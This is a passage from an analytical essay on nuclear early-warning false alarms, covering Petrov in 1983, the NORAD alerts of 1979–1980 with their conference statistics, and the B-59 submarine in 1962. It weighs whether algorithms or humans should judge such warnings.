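According to the state television report Вести.Ru's *Путин вспомнил историю о советском ракетчике на фоне внедрения ИИ в ВПК*, Putin explained that algorithms are fast, but people have intuition and can find unconventional solutions, which sometimes prove to be the only right ones. He called the limits on using AI in security a question of humanity's survival. He was not proposing a ban. The news agency ПРАЙМ's *Путин предупредил о рисках использования ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) reports that he also said nobody can stop technical progress and algorithms will take on more and more responsibility.

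Putin's two quoted sentences differ in strength, since "any algorithm would have" is much bolder than "could have turned out differently". Within hours, a second state television report, Мамров (2026), *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*, had him stating that no AI could have detected the error, which goes beyond both quotations. The same report mentions that the Russian army actively uses weapons with AI in Ukraine. Putin's use of Petrov to show what an individual can do and a machine can't also fits poorly with a 2006 press release in which Russia's mission to the United Nations denied that one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war.

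Sputnik, another state outlet, published *AI Lacks Morality or Values & Shouldn't Replace Humans in Decision-Making* (2026) on the same day. In it, Karen Kwiatkowski, a retired American air force officer, said that "wisdom can assert itself" while people remain in the chain, and that there had been examples of this in the nuclear arena.

Leins and Kaspersen, Brookings, Arab News and the Russian reports all fail to mention that the alarm very probably went up the chain of command without Petrov, that officers at several higher levels would have assessed it, or that Soviet leaders may have planned to wait for explosions before firing. These omissions make the argument about AI look stronger, because if Petrov's doubt alone prevented a war, whoever or whatever held his post would have decided the outcome.

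### What governments have promised

The official commitments are narrower than the speeches. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, in the words of the Brookings commentary, that AI should "never be empowered to decide to launch a nuclear war". Five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing had helped prepare for the agreement. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Informing a decision includes assessing a warning, which was Petrov's job. A country could keep the Biden–Xi promise while leaving all of that assessment to computers. Work at the United Nations has mostly dealt with military AI in general. Arab News reports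 that the General Assembly passed a resolution on it in December 2025, with the United States voting against, and that states held a first informal exchange in June 2026. In September 2026 a forum of 128 states agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons after late objections from the United States and Russia, which both still oppose binding negotiations.

### Whether a program would have endorsed the alarm

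The warning system already used an algorithm in 1983, and it got the answer wrong, which supports Putin. The computer at Serpukhov-15 sorted infrared signals into launches and everything else, a task engineers now call classification, and it gave a patch of sunlight its highest reliability rating. Its designers were proud of it, and if they had been free to replace Petrov with a program, they would probably have chosen one that accepted the computer's output and so confirmed the alarm.

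A program in Petrov's place, however, could not have launched anything. The system had already sent the top-grade warning up the chain automatically, so the difference would have been that nobody phoned the officers above to say it was false. That would have been worse, but the officers would still have had their own doubts and, within about 15 minutes, radars that showed nothing.

If a program had run the whole chain, including the launch, the outcome would have depended on the rule people gave it. A program told to fire on a satellite warning would have started a war. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, a program that followed it would have waited for nuclear explosions, detected none, and stood down. Brookings reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that Soviet doctrine probably required immediate retaliation, which Podvig and Blair disagreed about. Putin's choice of term raises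 the same difficulty, because Soviet officers might not have launched on warning even if the alarm had been confirmed.

Kania's imaginary officer creates another problem for the argument. If most officers in Petrov's position would have judged as he did, then the officers above him would probably have caught the error too, and a program at his level would not have led to war. That supports having people somewhere in the chain. If most would have trusted the computer, as Petrov believed of his colleagues, then a rule requiring a person in that position would usually have failed. In that case, the argument supports requiring people with Petrov's training, which is more demanding than requiring a human in the loop.

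It also matters whether Petrov used anything that a program could not. Each of his main stated reasons can go into a rule, and so can the silence of the radars, which many accounts add:

- If the system reports fewer than some number of missiles, treat an attack as less likely.
- If the sensor has a short record or a history of errors, count its report for less.
- If the raw picture shows no launch, or the radars show nothing by the time they should, mark the alarm as probably false.

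Soviet programmers could have written the first two in 1983. People had to read the picture then, though image recognition software could attempt it now.

### The alarm in invented numbers

A program could combine such reasons using Bayes' rule. It would multiply the odds of an attack, as estimated before the alarm, by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting this report during an attack divided by the probability of getting it when there is none.

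In an example with invented numbers, the odds of an American attack that night are 1 to 1,000,000. A real surprise attack would almost always involve far more than five missiles, so the chance of a five-missile signal is 0.01 if there is an attack and 0.001 if there is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.001, or 10, so the alarm raises the odds of an attack tenfold, to only 1 to 100,000. A program given those numbers would reject the alarm, as Petrov did. It would also do so with the higher chance of attack used earlier to examine his memory of 50-50 odds.

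A few lines of arithmetic would have been enough to reject the 1983 signal, so not every algorithm would have treated it as grounds for a strike.

But the program's result depends on the false-signal rate, which someone has to supply. Suppose its designers believed that their many checks limited false five-missile reports to one night in a billion. The likelihood ratio would then be 10 million, and the same formula would give odds of 10 to 1 in favour of an attack. The table shows both versions. Its last row assumes that the radars would miss a real attack only one time in a hundred, and that they normally show nothing when there is no attack.

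| | False report expected one night in 1,000 | False report expected one night in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of attack before the alarm | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of the five-missile report | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Odds after the report | 1 to 100,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Odds once the radars should have seen missiles and haven't | 1 to 10,000,000 | 1 to 10 |

The program would have accepted the alarm only if its assumed false-alarm rate was below one in 100 million nights, or about one in 270,000 years. Nobody could have justified such a low rate from experience, because the Soviet Union had accepted the satellites for service only nine months earlier. Even if they had worked perfectly for all of those 270 or so nights, the record would have been compatible with a false alarm every three months. A program using a rate that experience could justify would have rejected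 the alarm. The danger is that designers would instead choose a rate based on their confidence in the system.

Petrov's advantage over that program was a better estimate of how often the system went wrong, because he had helped install and debug it. An officer who had only the designers' figure for its error rate, and believed it, would have reached the same answer as the designers.

The odds also don't determine what a leader should do. A leader who thinks an attack is probably not happening might still act if waiting seemed disastrous, and the danger of waiting depends on the launch posture. Odds of 10 to 1 against an attack are terrifying to a government that must fire within minutes or lose its missiles, but a government that can retaliate after being hit has no reason to act on them.

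### What nobody had written down

Defenders of human judgment can reasonably reply that this arithmetic relies on hindsight. We now know that sunlight on high cloud could produce five false launches, and that the number five was a clue. The designers of the Oko system apparently didn't, and they may even have built in a rule that treated more launches as stronger evidence of an attack. The display moved up to a warning of missile attack as the count rose, so the extra launches apparently made the alarm more serious, while Petrov took the small total as a reason for doubt.

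Petrov also became more suspicious because the reliability grade was so high. It's hard to imagine a designer writing a rule to distrust a very high grade, since the grade was meant to tell officers when to trust the computer. People may be most useful in situations like this one, for which nobody thought to write a rule.

Two academic articles give the reply a theoretical basis. Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) summarises one, in which Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that AI depends on good data and clear judgment, and that both are often missing in war. They conclude that the human element will be more important in armies that rely more on AI. Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* makes the stronger claim that AI cannot reliably complement people in understanding a strategic situation, let alone replace them. (OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and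 act, a common military model of decision-making.)

Nuclear attack is an extreme case of the data problem, because no country has ever recorded the signals of a large one. A modern system that learns from examples would have to learn from exercises and simulations. Brookings imagines such an AI, trained on scenarios that "reflected the current conventional wisdom". It would have an advantage over the 1983 program because nobody would need to write down each rule, but it could still give a confident wrong answer to an input unlike anything in its training, such as sunlight reflected at an unusual angle. The false alarm is therefore still good evidence that designers miss things, however much the software has improved.

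The 1983 alarm is weaker evidence that people catch what designers miss. Petrov did so once, and he knew the system unusually well. Officers in an unfamiliar situation can also invent bad reasons or accept a machine's output when they should question it, and the cases where that happened need separate examination. In Breaking Defense's *Why a human in the loop can't control AI* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, expects human and machine error to compound each other, and he thinks the technologies are so opaque that "there's a limit to our understanding". Leins and Kaspersen's worry about lost skills makes this more pressing, because if future officers know only what the system's makers tell them, they will share the makers' blind spots.

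The choice between a person and a program is also partly false, since a warning centre can have both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program and an officer working alone each wrongly endorse one false alarm in ten. If an alarm goes forward only when both endorse it, and their mistakes are unrelated, one false alarm in a hundred gets through. If the officer tends to defer, and accepts half of the false alarms that the program has endorsed, one in twenty gets through, which is still better than either alone. The pair will also reject more real attacks, which a country can tolerate only if it doesn't need to fire early. Brookings allows for something like this when it says that AI can be a check on human thinking.

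There are also reasons to keep people in control that don't depend on what a machine would have done in 1983. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI obscures people's sense of responsibility for mistakes, and that this can make them more willing to use force. Kwiatkowski similarly says in her Sputnik interview that AI targeting makes it easy for officials to take no responsibility for the results. If they are right, a leader should have to make the decision personally even if a program would make fewer errors. Petrov's story illustrates the point, since he remembered dreading responsibility for a war, but Schwarz's argument doesn't depend on it.

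### Other lessons from the same night

The record of September 1983 could support a case for better sensors without any reference to AI. The error began with one satellite's view of one missile field, and a second satellite at a different angle would probably have exposed it. The Soviet Union apparently drew this lesson when it began using its backup satellite over the Atlantic. However, adding a sensor to correct a known fault does not correct faults that nobody has found yet.

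The two-sensor rule, dual phenomenology, also protects against satellite faults that nobody has foreseen. In the last row of the table, the radars detect nothing, which changes the overconfident program's odds from 10 to 1 for an attack to 10 to 1 against, even though nobody has corrected its mistaken figure. This works only if the errors are independent and the leaders wait for the second sensor, which for the Soviet Union in 1983 meant waiting for about half of the missiles' flight.

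Scharre writes that Petrov "needed more information. He needed more time." Both needs are reasons to give every officer and leader in the chain longer to decide, whether or not software assists them. Faster software could help by combining the sensor reports sooner, if commanders give the minutes saved to the people who must judge the result.

The broadest lesson is to adopt a posture that doesn't depend on warning. A country that plans to retaliate only after it has absorbed an attack can treat a false alarm as a fault to investigate. If Podvig is right, something close to this posture protected the world in 1983. But it requires forces that can survive a first strike and leaders who will wait to retaliate while they believe missiles are on the way. The country also gives up whatever deterrence the threat of an early launch provides.

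These lessons assume less about the 1983 alarm than the lesson about AI does. The argument for better sensors requires only that the alarm happened and was false, which nobody disputes. The arguments for a second sensor, more time and a patient posture also require that a false alarm could be dangerous if leaders acted on it quickly, which is true of any country that might launch on warning. None of these arguments depends on Petrov having stopped a war or on a guess about what a machine would have done in his place. The measures are compatible with keeping a person on duty, and they would also have protected the Soviet Union if the officer on duty had believed the computer.

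## American false alarms, 1979–1980, and the missing denominator

A run of false alarms in the United States between October 1979 and June 1980 is documented in memoranda to the White House, a Senate investigation and several years of official counts, whereas almost everything known about the Soviet alarm of 1983 comes from interviews and memoirs. The American records make it possible to ask what stopped each alarm and how many lesser-known alarms there were.

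NORAD, which the United States runs jointly with Canada, watched for attack from a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Warnings also went to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, to the Pentagon's command center, and to its backup post in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced how data moved among these four posts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, their report for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles reported directly to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results on. A fault in those computers could therefore show an attack on everyone's screens when no sensor had detected one.

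### Simulated missiles on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD immediately launched ten fighters, and that the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off from its base near Washington without the president.

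The missiles on the live displays came from software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, repeats the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a GAO audit for Congress, also traces the alarm to test data in the operational system. NORAD afterwards built a separate site for testing software.

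Eight minutes after the missiles appeared, NORAD concluded that there was no attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and the radar sites then told them that they were detecting no missiles. Checking directly with the radar sites mattered more than it would have in an ordinary sensor fault, because simulated data that enters the system after the sensors can imitate satellites and radars at the same time. Matching satellite and radar reports on a screen would not have confirmed an attack.

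Soviet leaders learned of the alarm, and on 14 November Leonid Brezhnev sent Jimmy Carter a secret message calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was most worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders. Sources had told the *New York Times* that the warning was not urgent enough for that. This may have reassured American readers, but it suggested to Moscow that nobody senior was in charge.

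### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other posts messages to prove that the lines were working. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, at random and differently for each post. NORAD had no display showing what it was sending, so its officers could not see the error.

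The first episode, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. Officers recognised it as a fault and did nothing, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The public learned of it only in 2012.

The second was more serious. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller also sent the alert bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screens cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then SAC's screens showed land-based missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's showed submarine missiles.

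By this time all four posts thought the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts' displays showed different attacks. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper, adds that the backup post in Maryland displayed nothing. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a conference of senior officers to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The procedure for such conferences required the Pacific commander's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

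NORAD then changed its program to recognise the error if it came back, and ran the computers in the same configuration to find the source. The false missile warning returned on 6 June. Brown told Carter that the modification had not immediately identified the error. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers nevertheless contained the alarm without calling in their seniors, although some SAC crews again started their engines. Officials blamed a chip worth 46 cents, but Brown reported that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests. By October, further analysis had made engineers more confident that the chip was the cause.

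The June alarm may also explain the most famous story about this period. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoir that William Odom woke his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Odom reported 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, so writers date the story to November 1979. But the June alarm came in the middle of the night and filled the screens with 2s, and Odom listened to that night's conference call, which he described as "eerie". Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and may have merged two alarms.

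### Doubt, sensors and procedure

Two other warnings from these months reached a conference of senior officers. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the news reached Odom, who wondered how to spend the four or five minutes he thought were left. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four real missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The area that one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

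| Date | Origin of the warning | Reaction | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | Radar misread a falling rocket body | Senior officers conferred | Unclear |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data on live displays | Ten fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | Radar sites reported no missiles; officers were already sceptical |
| 15 March 1980 | Real Soviet training launch | Senior officers conferred | Unclear, probably the missile's later track |
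| 28 May 1980 | Faulty chip | None | Officers recognised a fault within seconds |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Bomber crews started engines; one command aircraft took off | No sensor detections, and displays that disagreed |
| 6 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Some bomber crews started engines | Same checks, plus the memory of 3 June |

In November 1979 and on 3 June 1980, the decisive step was to compare the computer's summary with the sensors. People did this, but the comparison was simple enough that a machine could probably have made it. NORAD later automated part of it by installing an alarm that sounded whenever a message with missile numbers went out, and a program that checked each outgoing message against the data behind it. These cases give little support to the premise that a machine would have let the alarm through, though that premise is at least plausible for the 1983 computer.

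The alarm of 6 June is better evidence for the other side. Programmers had written a check for one known fault, but when the fault occurred, the check did not catch it straight away. The officers had an easy task, since they had seen nearly the same display three days before, but they did recognise the resemblance when the program did not.

Procedures could escalate the response as well as restrain it. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on an indication of attack from any source, so crews started their engines because of a faulty chip. SAC later changed the instructions so that under most conditions the officer first had to compare NORAD's message with the data arriving directly from the sensors. The flight of the Pacific command aircraft shows that a routine can continue after the reason for it has gone.

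Hart and Goldwater were not much troubled that bombers had started their engines. Aircraft have only minutes to escape an attack, and starting their engines commits nobody to a war. They concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to war, and that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. The second conclusion is fair, but they credit the collective judgment of people at four command posts. No American officer had to judge the warning alone, as Petrov does in the popular story, and if any one of them had believed the screens, the others could have told them what the sensors showed.

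Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same false alerts could have had worse results during Soviet missile tests or a serious dispute between the two countries. If the chip had failed while the four missiles launched in March were in the air, the sensors would have detected launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason for disbelieving the screens.

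### The American counts

American procedure had three levels of conference for handling warnings. At a missile display conference, the duty officers of the four posts evaluated the data. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could take first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but none is known to have taken place.

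*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives NORAD's yearly figures, which divide the lowest level of conference into two kinds. Officers held routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, or because someone had repositioned a sensor. They held the others to evaluate a possible threat to North America.

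| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

In seven years, American officers considered 999 possible threats, about one every two and a half days, and escalated six. Histories of near-misses usually mention two or three of the six.

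The figures are less reliable than they look. Possible threats rose sixfold, but Marsh attributes this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for calling a conference. The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 may also partly reflect a change in practice, since by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch. Marsh writes that in all six cases the site had no sign of a launch, but that can't be right for October 1979, when the radar site produced the false report, or for March 1980, when the missiles were real.

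The table omits some errors, and these matter most for a debate about computers in nuclear warning. Hart and Goldwater asked how often a computer or communications line produced a false warning with no outside cause. NORAD's spokesmen thought it happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

The published series ends in 1983. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts, but he gave no yearly totals. The *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) still used the same seven years. For the years before 1977 there are only scattered cases, such as one in October 1960, when the new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack.

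### Soviet alarms, and the countries with no record

No comparable table exists for the Soviet Union. Histories and memoirs describe individual cases, and Podvig writes that alarms reached the General Staff "with some regularity", which could mean several a year or several a month.

One of these cases closely resembles the American alarm of November 1979. On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show him how it worked, the commander ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data represented a missile attack from China, and the site sent an alarm to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In a related error in March 1979, the system mistook the stored path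 of an American missile, which operators used for calibration, for a real one. Neither alarm started the launch procedure.

Brezhnev told Carter in 1979 that "there should be no errors in such matters". Soviet forces had made almost the same error 22 months earlier, though it isn't clear whether anyone had told Brezhnev.

The 1978 case also bears on the dispute about Petrov. A false alarm reached the General Staff, and a centre above the radar site cancelled it. This supports Podvig's view that the layers above a duty officer could catch mistakes. The Oko satellites had not yet formally entered service, so the centre probably did not check the alarm against a second kind of sensor. Perhaps someone telephoned the site. A mistake that a telephone call would expose is easier to catch than a false satellite warning.

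The other nuclear states have published no such counts. Some have had little or no missile warning of their own for most of their history, so they may have had few false alarms. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, with missile flight times much shorter than half an hour, so a false alarm there would leave less time to reconsider.

### What the counts can rule out

Suppose that every alarm carries the same chance, *p*, of leading to nuclear war, and that the alarms are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of getting through *n* alarms without a war is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* would make a long run of harmless alarms very unlikely, so the run rules out large values. The usual convention is to reject any *p* that would have given the observed run less than a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives the upper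 bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For anything but a small *n*, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Events counted | *n* | Upper bound on the chance of war per event |
|---|---|---|
| One famous alarm | 1 | 95% |
| American threat assessment conferences, 1977–1983 | 6 | 39% |
| A list of thirteen near-misses | 13 | 21% |
| American conferences on possible threats, 1977–1983 | 999 | 0.3% |
| American routine conferences, 1977–1983 | 17,796 | 0.02% |

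These are upper limits on the chance of war, and the real chances could be far smaller, or zero. Petrov's case alone rules out almost nothing, and even thirteen such cases can't exclude a one-in-five chance of war each time. The thousand lesser-known alarms are much stronger evidence that a typical alarm is safe.

The number of alarms is important for judging how well people and procedures handle an alarm, but nearly useless for judging how likely a war is in a given year. If there are more alarms than we thought, each must be less dangerous, but there are also more of them every year, and the two effects cancel exactly. Seven years without a war put the upper bound on the annual probability of war at 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or 35 percent, whether those years contained six alarms or 17,796. Only more years without a war would lower that bound, and fifty in total would lower it to about 6 percent.

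Barrett and colleagues use a Bayesian version of the calculation, which starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely and then updates on alarms that did not lead to war. After *n* of these, the average estimate of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2). They apply it to the rarest kind of alarm, one that has convinced the officers and reached a national leader. In calm periods they count a single case, a Norwegian research rocket that Russian radars detected in 1995, so the average chance of a launch is one in three. For a crisis they find no case, which leaves the average at one half. These figures mostly reflect a lack of data, and we can learn very little about what a president or general secretary would do from even a thousand alarms that duty officers settled among themselves.

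### Why the alarms are not a fair sample

The formula assumes that alarms are independent, but the three from May and June 1980 had the same cause. If computer faults struck at random three times a year, the chance that one would be followed by two more within nine days would be about 1 in 400. A failed part produces alarms in clusters, and officers who have just seen one false alarm find the next easier to dismiss, so three such alarms should count as fewer than three in the formula. Engineers also repair the faults they find, which should make the next alarm safer, except when the repair fails, as it did on 6 June.

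Marsh's reassuring estimate depends on false alarms being independent of one another. She assumed one serious false alarm a year, arriving at random, and calculated how often a second would overlap with it for at least three minutes, the least time she thought a retaliatory launch would need. With a missile flight time of 30 minutes, the second alarm would have to come within 27 minutes of the first. The probability is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, which makes one such overlap every 19,467 years. She took this as a worst case for a policy of firing only when satellites and radars agree. But the November 1979 error began in the computers that both satellite and radar data passed through, so a single mistake could have made both appear to show an attack.

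A larger problem is that the conferences weren't comparable. Most of the 999 concerned a brief detection that several people could explain within minutes, and if these never had any chance of leading to war, they shouldn't count towards *n*. If only the six threat assessment conferences were dangerous, the upper bound on the risk of war from each goes back up to 39 percent. Even those six differed greatly, ranging from an alert over one falling rocket body to a false warning of 1,400 missiles.

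The timing of a false alarm also matters, because officers apply different rules in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account of how NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning advance evidence that an enemy was preparing to attack. Any two were enough for high confidence. In a grave crisis the intelligence would already point to war, so a false alarm from either satellites or radars would be enough. NORAD also planned to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as evidence of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it, though in quiet times the same loss would be treated as a fault to repair.

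This explains much of the disagreement among researchers in the 1980s who worked from NORAD's figures. An earlier model by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey had counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Marsh objected that NORAD settled these with ordinary surveillance and did not regard them as false alarms. She was right about peacetime. But Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, considered a long crisis between countries ready to launch on warning, when an unexplained detection could be enough to trigger an attack. They estimated that a false alarm that severe would occur about half the time. The estimate covers only how often such a false alarm would occur, and it depends on a launch-on-warning posture whose adoption was itself in dispute.

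No public count covers false alarms during a crisis of that kind, and more data on peacetime conferences would not fill that gap. Barrett and colleagues' main American example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American forces spent 30 days on raised alert, but the table starts in 1977.

### Dismissing a real attack

An officer who judges a warning can err by accepting a false one or rejecting a true one. Marsh argues that reducing either error must increase the other. This is true when the evidence stays the same and officers only become more or less willing to believe it, but a second sensor or a few extra minutes can reduce both errors.

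The record contains hundreds of chances to mistake a false alarm for an attack but no chances to dismiss a real attack, because nobody has ever fired nuclear missiles at a country with a missile warning system. An officer who checked every warning carefully and one who dismissed every warning without looking would both have been right about every false alarm since 1960, so we cannot use those alarms to tell the two officers apart.

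There are some reasons to worry about the second. After the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Marsh expected that decades without an attack would make operators hesitate over a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who had handled stray data so well on 3 June could have dealt with a real attack just afterward. They had noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after everyone agreed the data were wrong, and they did not answer the question.

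Petrov's reasoning has the same weakness, since his argument that five missiles were too few for an attack would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five. Exercises can test whether officers follow the steps, but officers usually know or suspect that they are in an exercise. A program would be no easier to assess, since its designers could measure how many false alarms it rejected but could test its response to attacks only in simulation.

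The damage from dismissing a real warning depends on a country's launch posture. A country that can wait to retaliate would still lose bombers and command posts that a prompt alert might have saved, and one that relies on firing early could lose most of its land-based missiles. But accepting a false warning can start a war, so it is reasonable to prefer officers who lean towards disbelief. That preference is based on the stakes, because the record does not show how often such officers would be wrong.

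## The submarine B-59 in October 1962: a near-miss that rests on few witnesses

Writers often tell Petrov's story alongside that of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer whom many credit with stopping a submarine captain from firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. American records show when and where the US Navy cornered the submarine. All the evidence about the torpedo comes from a few Soviet submariners, who spoke publicly more than thirty years later and disagreed with one another.

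### Four hours under the Sargasso Sea

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines, B-4, B-36, B-59 and B-130, left the Arctic for the Cuban port of Mariel, where Moscow planned a submarine base. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, write that each carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and that the US Navy did not know this. While the submarines were at sea, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 22 October President Kennedy announced a blockade of the island.

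A diesel submarine runs on batteries under water and has to come up to recharge them, which American patrols made very difficult. The boats were also unfit for warm seas. Dubivko's memoir *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* reports that on B-36, which he commanded, the machinery compartments reached 60 to 65°C, men on duty there often fainted within 20 minutes, and each man got 250 grams of drinking water a day.

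The Americans wanted the submarines to surface and identify themselves. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the US Navy set out a procedure on 24 October in which its ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals". The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said it never reached them. John Peterson, an American officer in the hunt for B-59, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the men below.

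On 27 October, hours after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, destroyers dropped these charges around B-59. Vadim Orlov, a 25-year-old radio intelligence officer on board, compares the noise in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* to sitting in a metal barrel while someone beats it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lights worked. After about four hours came a much stronger explosion. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and could not reach Moscow. Orlov says Savitsky flew into a rage, sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to assemble it for battle. Savitsky shouted that war might already have started above them and that "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, controlled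 his anger and decided to surface.

The submarine surfaced that evening, according to an American destroyer's log. A navy cable of 30 October reported that American ships had tracked it until it dived deep and escaped.

### Who could have heard the order

The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published Orlov's story, first in a newspaper article in 1995 and then in a book in 2002. Savitsky had died before he could give his side, but Arkhipov answered the article at a Moscow conference in October 1997. In his talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he called the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces.

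Arkhipov places the dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced. He says aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers command a surfaced submarine, with searchlights on and cannon firing. He then asks why B-59 did not use its weapons. The captain, Savitsky, could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, he says, and once the boat was under water nobody would have wondered whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. "That is war," he adds. But he says the lights blinded Savitsky so badly that he could not give any order, and when he could see again it was clear that the shots were going wide. Arkhipov doesn't mention his own part, and he uses the word "nuclear" only when he quotes the article's headline.

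Ryurik Ketov, the captain of B-4, gave a third version in a 2012 interview with Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive. He also sets the scene on the conning tower, but in his version Savitsky believed that war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

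Orlov and Ketov agree that the captain, Savitsky, called for the nuclear torpedo and then calmed down, but they disagree about whether the submarine was underwater, what provoked him and whether the torpedo officer heard him. Both accounts can be right only if Savitsky called for the weapon twice in one evening, which neither man claims.

The archive treats their accounts, and later ones by two other B-59 officers, as confirming that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, but it notes that none of these men witnessed the exchange on the tower. Ketov was on a different submarine. Arkhipov, the one surviving witness to that exchange, described an order only as something that might have happened.

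### An order or an outburst

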